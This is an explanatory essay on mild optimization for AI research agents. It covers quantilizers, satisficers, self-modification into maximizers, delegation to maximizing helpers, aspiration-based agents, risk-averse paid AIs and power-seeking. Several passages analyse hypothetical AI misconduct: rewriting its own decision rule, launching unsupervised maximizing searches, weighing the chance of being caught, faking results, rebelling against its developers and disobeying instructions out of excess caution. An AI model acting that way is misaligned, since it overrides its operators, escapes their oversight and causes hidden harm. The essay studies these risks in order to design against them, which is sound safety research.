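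Everitt and colleagues then assumed that false rewards are rare and that high true rewards are common. Their quantilizing agent explores every situation, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there. It doesn't use human behaviour. In the electrolyte example, this agent would be the satisficer that gives every passing plan an equal chance. That satisficer's average harm was about 337 because two of the three passing plans were harmful. Everitt and colleagues avoid this outcome by assuming that good options greatly outnumber bad ones.

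The calculation goes as follows. Let $f$ be the fraction of states with false rewards, and let rewards run from 0 to 1. The paper assumes that at most a fraction δ of states have a true reward below δ, so at least a fraction 1 − δ make it onto the list. In the worst case all the false states are on the list too, so the chance of picking one is at most $f/(1-\delta)$. The agent's average true reward is then at least

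$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{f}{1-\delta}\right).$$

A higher threshold raises the reward from a good pick but shortens the list, which makes a bad pick more likely. The best compromise is $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{f}$, which gives an average reward of at least $(1-\sqrt{f})^2$. If one state in a thousand is false ($f = 0.001$), the threshold is about 0.97 and the agent loses at most about 0.06 per step compared with an agent that knows the true rewards. Under the same assumptions, an ordinary reward maximizer can lose nearly all the reward.

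Choosing at random helps because false rewards tend to be in the places the agent prefers. If they were scattered at random, a maximizer would be just as safe. The benefit also depends on what the agent randomizes over. Everitt and colleagues describe a choice in which one action leads to a good state and many others all lead to a single state with a false reward. An agent that randomizes over actions nearly always ends up in the false-reward state, while one that randomizes over the two states ends up there half the time. A research agent could make the same mistake by choosing at random among ten experimental protocols that all depend on one faulty instrument.

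The experiments were small, with agents moving around a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, while one, two or four others had a true reward of 0.9. A standard learning agent spent almost all its time on the false tile, and its average true reward never exceeded about 0.03. With four good tiles, the quantilizing agents averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on δ. With only one, they averaged 0.38 at the lowest threshold and 0.05 at the highest, both below the 0.45 expected from an even choice between the good tile and the false one. The results also varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.39 in the four-tile runs, as one would expect when an agent picks a tile once and stays there.

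Everitt and colleagues also designed a version for agents that can't stay in one place. It chooses among policies that get their rewards from separate sets of states. They call it impractical because it has to evaluate every policy before choosing one.

### Later tests and a different guarantee

More recent experiments have mostly tested relatives of the quantilizer, such as best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. No output becomes more than n times as likely as under the model itself, so harm grows by at most a factor of n. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies this method to models that control robots from images and written instructions. As n grew, best-of-n increasingly selected candidates whose predicted scores were too high. One of the remedies tested is to spread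 the choice over several high-scoring candidates, much as a quantilizer does.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replace Taylor's assumption about harm with the assumption that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r over the situations a base policy encounters. They penalize the agent for departing from that policy, using the chi-squared divergence, which grows quickly when the agent does something much more often than the base policy would. For a quantilizer whose cutoff falls between two options, this divergence is exactly 1/q − 1. They tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and training a language model from human feedback. In each case, maximizing the proxy alone earned less true reward than the base policy, while maximizing it with the penalty earned more. They mention quantilizers as an alternative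 but did not test them.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, trained agents against the worst true reward that is consistent with a given correlation. In five simulated environments, their agents had better worst-case results than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. They also proved a lower bound on how much an agent improves on the base policy, provided that it never does anything the base policy would never do. If $m$ is the agent's gain in proxy score, measured in standard deviations of human practice, and $\chi^2$ is the divergence, the gain in true reward is at least

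$$r\,m - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2}$$

standard deviations of the true reward. This bound doesn't need an upper limit on hidden benefits, so it could apply to research where Carey's condition fails.

It applies to the electrolyte example if one unit of harm again cancels one unit of score. If plan E were harmless, the correlation between score and true value over human practice would be about 0.52. For a quantilizer with q = 0.5, $m$ would be 0.92 and the divergence would be 1, which guarantees an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations, or about a third of a point. The actual improvement would be about 1.5 points.

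With E's harm back at 1000, the correlation falls to about −0.04, so the condition no longer holds. One researcher in a thousand is enough to change the correlation's sign, and operators could easily miss this. If they examined 100 past projects, they would have a 90% chance of finding no example of E, and they would then probably estimate the correlation at about 0.5. Taylor's bound would still hold, but without E in their sample they would also put its main input, the average harm of human practice, at 0.49, a third of its true value.

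## Would a bounded agent turn itself into a maximizer or build one?

The harm figures for satisficers and quantilizers hold only while the agent keeps its decision rule. An agent that can edit its own code or build other agents might drop the rule. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that turning itself into a maximizer is a very easy way for a satisficer to reach its threshold.

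### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong had in mind the expected-score satisficer, which accepts any plan with an expected score of at least $r$. His argument has three steps.

1. A maximizer gets at least as high an expected score as a satisficer in the same position. Wherever the two would choose differently, the maximizer's choice has the higher expected score.
2. If a satisficer has a plan that meets its threshold, it could also become a maximizer and leave the maximizer to carry out that plan or a better one. This meets the threshold too.
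3. If the plan is complicated and the agent can easily rewrite itself, rewriting is the simpler of the two.

He concluded that we should assume satisficers are about as dangerous as maximizers unless programmers ban every variant of this move, and do it extremely well.

In the electrolyte example, an agent with a threshold of 8 could spend months on the careful new design (plan C). It could also change one line of its own code so that it takes the highest-scoring plan instead of the first one that scores at least 8. The rewritten agent would enter the forbidden line of inquiry (plan E), which scores 10, so rewriting the code meets the threshold. The hidden harm would rise from 0 to 1000 even though the threshold is still 8.

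### A game show in which only switching passes

A reader called BruceyB described a case in which a satisficer has to switch to maximizing, and Armstrong added a pointer to it in his post. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she turns those down.

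Before the toss, Sally works out that if she is still a satisficer when she wins, she will take the 9 paperclips, because 9 meets her threshold. Her expected prize would then be ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. A maximizer would hold out for the 10, so its expected prize is ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Sally therefore rewrites herself as a maximizer, because only then does her expected prize meet the threshold.

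The problem arises because she applies the same threshold before and after the toss. Beforehand, she needs 10 paperclips from winning to make up for the 8 she might get from losing. Once she has won, she no longer has a loss to make up for, so 9 is enough.

Sally needs to switch only if her threshold is above 8.5 and no higher than 9. At 8.5 or below, she can stay as she is, and above 9, switching doesn't help. But research projects can easily have the same structure. Suppose that half of all materials are so difficult that an agent can only do standard screening, which scores 6, while the other half let it choose between plans C, D and E. An agent with a threshold of 8 will take C when it can, so its expected score at the start of the project is (6 + 8)/2 = 7. Cutting corners (plan D) would raise this to 7.5. Only E raises it to 8, so the agent can meet its threshold only by making sure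 that it will choose E if it gets the chance, which raises the average harm from 0 to 500.

One reader objected that Sally should value the game at 9 from the start and be content with that until she loses the toss. But the game is worth 9 only if she will refuse the first prize, and she knows she won't. If she wrongly believed she would refuse it, she would see no need to switch and would average 8.5. The example therefore assumes that the agent can predict its own later choices.

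She also has less drastic options than permanently becoming a maximizer. Binding herself to refuse the 9 paperclips would be enough, if she could do it. Other readers pointed out that an agent using updateless decision theory would act on such a commitment anyway. Under this theory, an agent responds to each situation in the way it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, so it in effect chooses a policy for the whole show before the toss and never needs to rewrite itself.

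Armstrong inferred that such an agent would often behave as a maximizer already. A reply in the same discussion qualified this by pointing out that when several policies meet the threshold, the agent can still choose among them as it did before. In the materials example, an agent that planned ahead would have to choose E with a threshold of 8, but it could settle for D with a threshold of 7.5 or C with a threshold of 7. So planning ahead makes a satisficer act like a maximizer only if its threshold is as high as the best policy can reach.

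### Whether a maximizer always does at least as well

The first step of the argument is true by definition if the maximizer has the same information as the satisficer and can compare every option, which no real agent can do. Some of Armstrong's readers said that a satisficer, properly understood, stops searching when the gain from more search wouldn't justify the extra computation. Others replied that such an agent is maximizing its score minus a penalty for computation. On this view, limited computing power is a reason to stop searching early, but a maximizer that includes the penalty will stop early too.

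Armstrong allowed for an exception when others penalize the agent for being a maximizer. This could well apply to research agents, since operators might shut down an agent they caught rewriting itself. Suppose a shutdown means a score of 0 and the rewritten agent otherwise scores 10. If $d$ is the chance of getting caught, rewriting has an expected score of $10(1-d)$, which meets a threshold of 8 only if $d$ is at most 20%. A lower threshold weakens this deterrent. With a threshold of 3, rewriting would still meet the threshold at a 70% chance of getting caught.

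Another reader asked about an agent that must meet several thresholds at once, since maximizing one quantity could ruin another. A battery agent might need a cycle score of at least 8 and a fire-safety score of at least 5. Armstrong answered that we can combine the two into a single score, which measures how far the agent is above whichever threshold it is closest to missing. A maximizer of that score would do what the satisficer needs. The reader replied that this maximizer might be less dangerous, because the more things an agent has to maintain, the harder it is to neglect something connected with them. That seems right, but the protection is limited. A fire-safety threshold could rule out plan D if the harm in D is fire, but it wouldn't prevent harms unrelated to fire.

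### Which satisficers the argument covers

A capped maximizer, which gains nothing from scores above its cap, has a good reason not to become an ordinary maximizer. An ordinary maximizer would take a one-in-a-billion gamble if the possible score were high enough, and if the capped agent had handed over its decisions, it would then almost certainly end up with nothing.

This is not very reassuring, because the capped agent already maximizes something. Armstrong and one of his critics argued about this and eventually agreed that satisficers of the kind he defined tend to become maximizers, and that those with a capped score are maximizers from the start.

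The probability satisficer, which accepts any plan with a high enough chance of reaching a target, would also refuse to become an agent that takes long shots. But it could become an agent that maximizes the chance of reaching the target, and Bostrom feared it might adopt this kind of plan. According to *Mild optimization*, a reference page on LessWrong, doing so would probably meet its threshold.

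### A satisficer may switch, but it often has no reason to

Unlike Sally, most satisficers don't have to become maximizers. If an agent already has a plan that meets its threshold, it gains nothing by its own standard from becoming one. One commenter noted that an agent without such a plan can leave its code unchanged and make the decisions a maximizer would.

Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer meets the threshold, while staying a satisficer may not. An agent that stays as it is has not yet found an electrolyte. This is fair, but it means the agent is choosing between rewriting itself and carrying out a particular research plan, and both can meet the threshold. Its choice depends on how it breaks ties or which option it considers first.

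Arbital's *Other-izing*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, describes another odd thing a satisficer may do. Suppose its threshold is 0.95 and it has a policy with expected utility 0.98. It could follow that policy most of the time and a worthless one about 3% of the time, and still average 0.95. The satisficing rule allows this waste, but that alone is a poor reason to predict it. The same is true of becoming a maximizer, unless something makes that option more attractive or easier to find.

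Armstrong's third step tries to supply the missing reason, that rewriting takes less work. How much less depends on how the agent is built. For an agent with an explicit decision rule, *Mild optimization* points out that taking the highest-ranked solution is often as easy as taking a random high-ranked one. A neural network has no single line of code that holds its decision rule, so it would have to retrain itself, which takes data and hardware and could attract attention. But the ordinary software around the network may contain such a line. For example, a program that samples twenty research plans and accepts the first adequate one needs only a small change to accept the best.

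### Reflective stability

Eliezer Yudkowsky's entry *Reflective stability* names the property that satisficers lack. An agent is reflectively stable in some respect if, when it changes its code or builds a successor, it chooses only versions that think the same way in that respect. An agent that cares only about paperclips has a stable goal, because it expects a successor with a different goal to make fewer paperclips. A satisficer's decision rule is not stable, because the satisficer may also approve of a maximizing successor.

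A weaker property is reflective consistency, which means that the agent would approve of a successor like itself but might also approve of others. Both Yudkowsky's entry and *Mild optimization* say that satisficers are reflectively consistent. Armstrong's later post *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* says they are not, because a satisficer will sometimes prefer to become a maximizer. The post also describes an odd design, with an upper limit as well as a lower one, that does not immediately prefer to become a maximizer. The game show example explains the disagreement. With a threshold of 8.5, Sally would approve of staying a satisficer, but with a threshold of 9 she would not. A satisficer approves of a successor like itself only when it expects that successor to do well enough.

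Researchers have tried to prove which properties an agent would keep. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time. They proved that an agent that chooses its whole policy at once to maximize expected utility never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself.

The proof compares two policies. In one, a robot alters its own circuits with a soldering iron and then behaves differently. In the other, it only pretends to use the soldering iron, in a way that no observer could detect, and then behaves as the altered robot would have. The proof assumes that the world responds only to outward behaviour, which Demski and colleagues call fairness. Under this assumption, both policies have the same expected utility, so the robot does not need to modify itself. Fairness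 excludes Armstrong's exception, in which others punish an agent for the way it thinks.

Their theorem concerns maximizers, but the comparison also works for a satisficer that chooses whole policies. If it could reach a score by rewriting itself, it could also reach that score by acting as if it had. Like Sally, it therefore has no need to rewrite itself, but it is still free to do so. Even if it doesn't, operators gain little protection, because a satisficer that perfectly imitates a maximizer does the same harm.

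Demski and colleagues describe their results as preliminary sketches and find this one unsatisfying, because a real agent can't work out its response to every situation in advance. It has to leave some decisions to its later self and trust that self without knowing what it will choose. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare this to driving in an unfamiliar city, where we plan a route before we go but rely on our later selves to handle the details.

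That trust is hard to formalize for agents that reason by proof. According to Demski and Garrabrant, Löb's theorem, a result in logic, leads to inconsistency when an agent trusts its future self because it trusts its own reasoning. An agent that trusts its future self without any reason can put a task off forever, because it always expects to do it later. The positive results they knew of covered only limited decision rules, such as satisficers that aim for a threshold. Theorists have had some success in showing that a satisficer can approve of another satisficer whose choices it can't predict, but it can still approve of a maximizer too. The theory is unfinished, and in *Coherent Care* Demski describes trying to settle on an achievable next theorem.

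### Building a maximizer to do the work

An agent that cannot edit its own code may still be able to write new code. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, one commenter argued that self-modification was never the main problem. He said that a simple and effective way to meet a threshold is often to build a maximizing "minion" that gathers resources, and that the minion may keep running unsupervised after its maker is satisfied. All three steps of Armstrong's argument apply to the minion. If a maximizer would reach the threshold, building one is good enough for the agent, and it may be less work than doing the research.

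Penalizing the agent for effort could make this worse. Suppose the agent loses 0.01 points for each round of tests that it runs itself. It would lose 0.1 points for running ten rounds, but perhaps as little as 0.01 for writing a program to run them. Unless the penalty also counts the program's work, it encourages the agent to delegate. *Mild optimization* similarly suggests that a sufficiently capable human who wanted to avoid unreasonable effort might start building an AI to do the task.

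An agent might have the goal of finding an electrolyte that survives 1,000 charging cycles. It sets up an automated search in which a model proposes materials, a robotic laboratory tests them, and the results are used to train the model further. The agent could set the search to stop at the first material that survives 1,000 cycles, or to find the material that survives the most. Either search will probably deliver what the agent needs. The first search then ends, while the second keeps ordering chemicals and using laboratory time, with a growing incentive to skip fire tests as safe improvements run out. The agent has no reason to shut the second search down, because the agent's goal doesn't cover what the search does afterward.

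In *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals*, a 2026 forum question, Jemal Young lists ways a model could come to behave like the second search, including training on open-ended tasks and reinforcement learning in which rewards keep adding up, with no final reward and no penalty for taking longer. An agent could easily set up that kind of reward by accident, because cycle life is an obvious reward for a battery search and the programmer has to add a stopping point separately.

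Most helpers that maximize something are harmless, however. A program that tries ten learning rates and keeps the best one is maximizing over only ten options. Training a neural network usually means adjusting its internal numbers to raise a score or lower an error, but the resulting model may only predict how long a material will last. Training runs also normally end after a fixed number of steps. A helper is dangerous when it can act on the world, has many options to search through and has no instruction to stop.

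A bounded agent could also build something dangerous that isn't a maximizer. Another commenter mentioned a machine that makes paperclips and copies of itself, which could be extremely dangerous without being close to a maximizer. This makes it hard to write a rule against dangerous helpers. *Mild optimization* notes that even a thermostat forces part of the world towards a particular temperature, and a ban on everything of that kind would leave a research agent with almost no tools. Arbital adds that parts of the agent itself may not satisfice. An agent that accepts any adequate research plan might still use a maximizing search to think of plans, and those plans could already be extreme.

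There is little direct evidence of this. *Mild optimization* says that self-replacement and the deliberate creation of optimizers, whether inside the agent or in its environment, are hard to demonstrate in current machine learning algorithms and hard to represent faithfully in a toy problem. In a reply under the 2026 question, Young wrote that the idea of a model becoming a maximizer to reduce its uncertainty had no empirical grounding so far. But an agent no longer needs unusual abilities to delegate. In Epoch AI's test, two models used thousands of GPU-hours to train other models because that was their assigned task. A satisficing agent with the same access could launch an open-ended training run simply because such runs are a standard way to get results.

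### Whether a quantilizer would do the same

MIRI presented quantilizing as a possible answer to this objection. Maximizing can be an excellent way to satisfice, but it is not necessarily a good way to quantilize, because a quantilizer has no threshold to reach. It draws from the top fraction q of what human researchers would do, and turning itself into a maximizer is just one of the options. If one researcher in a million would choose that option in the agent's position, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses it at most once in 100,000 times. The same limit applies to building a maximizing helper. MIRI's answer therefore depends on delegation to a maximizer being very rare in the base distribution.

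Demski and Garrabrant are less hopeful, and say that quantilization seems unlikely to tile, because a quantilizing agent has no special reason to preserve its rule when it improves itself or builds new agents. *Mild optimization* sounds more positive, saying that a quantilizer "isn't just as happy to rewrite itself as a maximizer". The two claims are compatible. A satisficer treats all options that meet its threshold alike, whereas a quantilizer is unlikely to choose an option that humans rarely choose, such as becoming a maximizer. But the quantilizer attaches no value to remaining a quantilizer.

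A quantilizer would also rarely build another quantilizer. Suppose that one in a thousand human researchers who build a new research agent would make it a quantilizer. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that draws from their practice would then do so at most 1% of the time, because of the same 1/q limit that makes it unlikely to turn into a maximizer. The rest of the time, it would build some other kind of agent that people build, favouring the kinds that push the proxy score highest because it ranks its options by expected score.

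An agent might have a reason to keep the rule if it valued the guarantee. *Mild optimization* describes quantilizing as the best response to an adversary who can make unlikely outcomes arbitrarily bad. An agent that wanted the best result against such an adversary would see a maximizing successor as a mistake, because the successor would aim at a single outcome that the adversary could spoil. An ordinary quantilizer instead ranks plans by their proxy score, and a maximizing successor may rank very high.

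Whether the agent builds a maximizer therefore depends largely on whose practice it imitates. Few battery chemists would build an autonomous agent to answer a research question. But machine learning researchers routinely train systems to maximize scores, so an agent that imitates them could do the same as part of its ordinary work.

The electrolyte example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a tenth of the researchers who do standard screening, or 3% of all researchers, do it by training a model to search for the material with the longest cycle life. Their models are weak and the researchers watch them closely, so the models do no harm, and the average harm of human practice is still 1.49. The research agent can train a much stronger model and leave it unattended. This model enters the forbidden line of inquiry, so training it has an expected score of 10 and a harm of 1000. A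 quantilizer with q = 0.1 now behaves as follows.

| Option | Share of human practice | Chance that the quantilizer picks it | Harm when the agent does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to search | 0.03 | 30% | 1000 |
| E: forbidden line of inquiry | 0.001 | 1% | 1000 |
| D: cutting corners | 0.049 | 49% | 10 |
| C: careful new design | 0.15 | 20% | 0 |

The average harm is 0.30 × 1000 + 0.01 × 1000 + 0.49 × 10 = 314.9. The operators expected at most 14.9, ten times the human average.

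Taylor's theorem is still correct. It limits how much more often the agent chooses an option than humans do, and it assumes that the option does the same harm whoever chooses it. If the human researchers' models had been as strong and as poorly supervised as the agent's, the average harm from human practice would have been 31.49, and the theorem's limit on the agent's average harm would have been ten times that, or 314.9. The operators mistakenly used the harm that resulted when people trained weaker models under supervision.

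The operators could reduce the error by describing the options in more detail, so that "train a small model and check its proposals" and "train a powerful agent and leave it running" count as separate acts. If only one researcher in 100,000 would do the second, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do it at most one time in 10,000. But the operators would need to know which differences matter, and the record of past research contains few examples of people training systems much more capable than the ones they had. The protection against delegation is weakest for agents that do AI research, because building optimizers is a normal part of the job.

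## Can a satisficer be designed to stay one, and would it then be safe?

A satisficer's rule sets a minimum score but no maximum, so it allows the satisficer to create a maximizing successor. The most direct fix is to add a maximum.

### An upper limit as well as a lower one

In 2017 Stuart Armstrong described the doubly bounded satisficer, which accepts a plan only if its expected score lies between two limits. Suppose a research agent has limits of 7 and 8.5. Among the five electrolyte plans, only the careful new design (C), which scores 8, passes. Rewriting itself as a maximizer would lead to the forbidden line of inquiry (E), which scores 10. That is above the upper limit, so the agent rejects the rewrite. It rejects a maximizing helper for the same reason.

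The protection works only if a maximizer would exceed the upper limit. Sally, the satisficer on the game show, could expect 9 paperclips as a maximizer and 8.5 if she remained a satisficer. With limits of 8.8 and 9.5, she would still rewrite herself, because 9 is within the limits and 8.5 is too low. An agent working on a difficult material is in a similar position if even its best plan scores no more than 8.5.

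The agent can also bring the average back down by sometimes choosing a lower-scoring option. It could toss a coin, then become a maximizer on heads or do standard screening (B) on tails. The expected score is (10 + 6)/2 = 8, which passes, and the average harm is 500. Or it could build a machine that maximizes the chance of a final score between 7 and 8.5. That machine's average score would pass too, but it would keep checking and acquiring equipment without end, which is the behavior that worried Bostrom.

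The agent also has a problem when an early test goes well. If the result raises its expected score to 9, the agent is over its limit and has to lower the score. Ruining its own sample 6% of the time would be enough. Operators would accept some waste in exchange for safety, but this design doesn't guarantee safety.

### Planning for an average result

SatisfIA, a research project on agents that do not maximize, has developed a more careful version. Its agents aim for the expected total of some measured quantity to equal a target, called an "aspiration". They plan many steps ahead and adjust the target as they go.

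For a single quantity, the method runs as follows.

1. For every situation that could arise, the agent works out the highest and lowest expected totals it could still achieve. The target must lie in this range at the start.
2. It picks two candidate actions, one that can bring the expected total to the target or below and one that can bring it to the target or above.
3. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the target.
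4. Once it sees what happened, it moves the target to the same relative position in the new range and repeats the process.

SatisfIA illustrates this with an agent that shops for apples. Walking always gets it to the market in time, while the bus does so two times in three. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples. Suppose the target is 3 apples and the agent takes the bus. It can then average between 2 and 4 apples, so the target is the midpoint of the range. If it arrives in time, the range becomes 3 to 6 and the target becomes 4.5, also the midpoint, which it meets by buying one pack or two with equal probability. If it arrives too late, it gets no apples, so the overall average is ⅔ × 4.5 = 3.

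This also solves Sally's problem. Before the coin toss, her possible averages run from 8.5 to 9. If her target is 9, the top of that range, it moves to 10, the top of the new range, after she wins. She then turns down the 9 paperclips and has no need to rewrite herself.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once, so the target becomes a region. It gives the example of a shopper who wants ten apples or oranges in total, at no more than a euro each. Operators of a research agent could ask for a cycle-life score between 7 and 8 and at most a 1% chance of fire.

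With $d$ quantities, the agent first finds $d+1$ reference plans whose average results surround a point in the target region. At each step it freely picks any available action, plus one balancing action in the direction of each reference plan. It gives each of these actions its own target region by shifting the current region, and shrinking it if necessary, to fit what that action can achieve. It then calculates probabilities for choosing among the actions that keep the overall average inside the current region while making the freely chosen action as likely as possible. Dima and colleagues prove that the agent always meets a feasible target if its model of the world is correct.

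An agent that starts as a satisficer may even drift away from maximizing. Suppose it initially aims for a score of at least 7, so its target region extends up to the best achievable score. The region can shrink from step to step, so its upper end may later fall below the best achievable score. If the agent maximized from then on, it would overshoot the region.

The proof assumes the agent has a complete model with a finite number of situations, none of which it can enter twice. Nobody has such a model of a working laboratory. Dima and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could approximate the quantities the method needs, and report encouraging preliminary experiments with a single quantity.

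SatisfIA has a bigger gap on self-modification. It treats the agent as entirely separate from its environment and leaves agents that are part of it for later work. It also assumes that programmers hand-code the decision rule and that training never changes it. The agent keeps its rule because it has no way to change it. If "become a maximizer" were one of the actions in its model, it could balance that action against a poor one, as the doubly bounded satisficer does with its coin. To find the range for a single quantity, the agent also has to compute a full maximizing plan, so the dangerous plan is already in its memory.

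### What an exact target leaves open

Suppose the operators set a target of exactly 7 for the five plans. An even mix of B and C meets it, since (6 + 8)/2 = 7, and does no harm. So does routine replication (A) with probability 3/7 and the forbidden inquiry with probability 4/7:

$$\tfrac{3}{7} \times 3 + \tfrac{4}{7} \times 10 = 7.$$

The harm of that mix is 4/7 × 1000, or about 571. Both mixes get the same score, so safety depends on the rule that chooses between them.

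SatisfIA gives the example of an agent told to return the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level. The agent could randomize between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with probabilities that make the expected temperature equal the target.

Dima and colleagues see this freedom as the main advantage of their design. A maximizer usually has only one or a few best plans, but many plans meet a target, so the agent can use other criteria to choose a safe one. They suggest several criteria, including keeping the variation in the total small and staying close to a default such as observed human behaviour. The table applies these two to the electrolyte example, with the two-extremes mix for comparison. It measures closeness to human practice by KL divergence, which is the average, over the agent's choices, of the logarithm of the agent's probability of choosing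 a plan divided by the human probability.

| How the agent reaches an average of 7 | Mix of plans | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Least variation in score | B 50%, C 50% | 0 |
| Closest to human practice | A 12%, B 30%, C 38%, D 20%, E 0.6% | about 8.3 |
| Lowest and highest plans only | A 43%, E 57% | about 571 |

Either criterion is far better than the two extremes. The first does best here because the harmful plans happen to have extreme scores. If standard screening had the harm of 1000 instead, the agent with the least variation would cause a harm of 500, compared with 300 for human researchers.

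The safety of staying close to human practice depends less on which plans are harmful, but KL divergence can stay small even when a rare plan becomes much more common. Here it allows the rarest plan, E, to become 6.4 times as common as among human researchers. A quantilizer with q = 0.45 also averages about 7, but it makes no plan more than 2.2 times as common, and its average harm is 3.3.

Another of their criteria, disordering potential, is meant to detect danger without referring to the score or to people. It measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given situation, if it malfunctioned or set out to do so. When the result of every action is certain, this is the logarithm of the number of different courses of action still open to the agent. An agent that kept it low would avoid getting control of equipment it did not need. But the measure can miss orderly harms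 such as faking a result, which changes a few numbers in a file and leaves the laboratory as predictable as before.

Dima and colleagues advise against minimizing any of these criteria outright, since that would bring back the problem of optimizing a flawed measure. They propose summing the criteria into a penalty and making actions with a high penalty less likely. They also say that choosing randomly among adequate actions is itself a safety measure, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. That holds only when harmful options are scarce, but two of the three electrolyte plans that pass a threshold of 8 are harmful.

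### Giving extra gains less and less value

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, keeps expected-utility maximization but changes the utility function. It proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power, so that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last. Developers would also pay them for their work. An AI with unintended goals could spend its wages on those goals, and would have something to lose by rebelling.

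The recommended utility function is

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w},$$

where $w$ is the AI's wealth in dollars and $\alpha$ sets how risk-averse it is. With $\alpha = 0.01$, utility is about 0.63 at $100 and 0.993 at $500, and it never reaches 1. Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the universe and a 50% chance of leaving it with nothing. The rebellion is then worth at most 0.5. If the AI is 51% sure that people will keep their promise to pay, an offer of about $394 is worth slightly more. An AI that simply maximized expected resources would want over half the universe.

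A much less risk-averse AI, with $\alpha$ ten thousand times smaller, would need an offer of about $3.94 million, which its developers might still be able to afford. But if $\alpha$ is too large, such as 0.1, the AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than take a 51% chance of being paid $394.

Diminishing value alone doesn't make an agent choose safer research. If a research agent applied it to the proxy score and knew all five scores, it would still choose plan E, because 10 is worth more than 8 however little the last two points add. The proposal works by making the agent unwilling to gamble with its wages. Suppose the operators pay $400 for honest work, which has a utility of 0.982, and the agent is 95% sure of getting it if it chooses plan C. The expected utility of C is then 0.95 × 0.982, or about 0.93. If the agent would lose everything when caught at E, it would choose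 E only if it thought its chance of getting away with it was above 93%, even for an unlimited reward, but a reliable way to hide would put the chance above that threshold.

Forethought accepts that an AI will rebel, whatever it is paid, if it is nearly certain of succeeding. It hopes that developers will first have AIs that are less sure of success, and can pay them to reveal their goals and help with safety research.

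This design is more likely to be stable than a satisficer, because an agent that maximizes expected utility has a reason to keep its utility function. Some kinds of risk aversion disappear when a choice is repeated many times. An agent might prefer a certain $40 to one coin flip for $100, but prefer ten such flips to ten certain payments of $40. Under the recommended function, one flip is always worth about $38 and ten independent flips are worth about $380, so the agent takes the certain money either way. It also doesn't take bigger risks as it gets richer. In replies to readers, Forethought contrasts this design with quantilizing, which is not expected-utility maximization, and adds that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

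Strong risk aversion also creates problems. The same utility function falls steeply below zero, so the AI cares intensely about avoiding disasters. In one of Forethought's examples, an AI gives up a near-certainty of getting any number of paperclips it wants rather than accept a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 paperclips it hates. An AI that felt this way about safety research might disobey any instruction that slightly raised the chance of losing all of it. Forethought argues that payment would often outweigh this concern, since an AI with money to spend after a disaster can reduce the harm, but says the problem is not fully solved.

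Whether training can produce such preferences is partly an empirical question. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B to be risk-averse about small sums (*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, 2026). According to Forethought, the preference carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically large sums.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four open models to behave as though the description were always in their prompt. When the researchers changed the format of the test questions, the best versions of the two Qwen models chose the intended option 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the original format. Luck may explain some of the lead, since these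 were the best of twelve versions. On the two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better, and the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question near the point of indifference. All four models also more strongly preferred immediate rewards after training, which could make a promise of payment in five years less persuasive.

Without such training, models are far from the target. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) finds that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of a gamble's expected value for certainty at the lowest stakes tested, and about 15% at $10 million. By contrast, an agent with $\alpha = 0.01$ would value a coin flip for $10 million at $69. All of these tests measure what models say they would do with imaginary money, and nobody can safely test a model on a real chance to take over the world.

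### Whether avoiding maximization is enough

Even if one of these repairs works and the agent never becomes a maximizer, it could still have reasons to gather resources or resist being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove that such tendencies do not require maximizing.

Their simplest case is the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. A goal can assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in six different orders, which the table lists. The satisficer accepts any outcome worth at least 5 and picks among those with equal probability.

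| Value of death | Value of cherry | Value of apple | Maximizer | Satisficer's chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Dies | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Dies | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Survives | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Survives | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Survives | 100% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Survives | 100% |

The maximizer survives under four of the six goals. The satisficer never favours death, and its average chance of survival is also two thirds. Survival is this likely only because it leads to two of the three outcomes.

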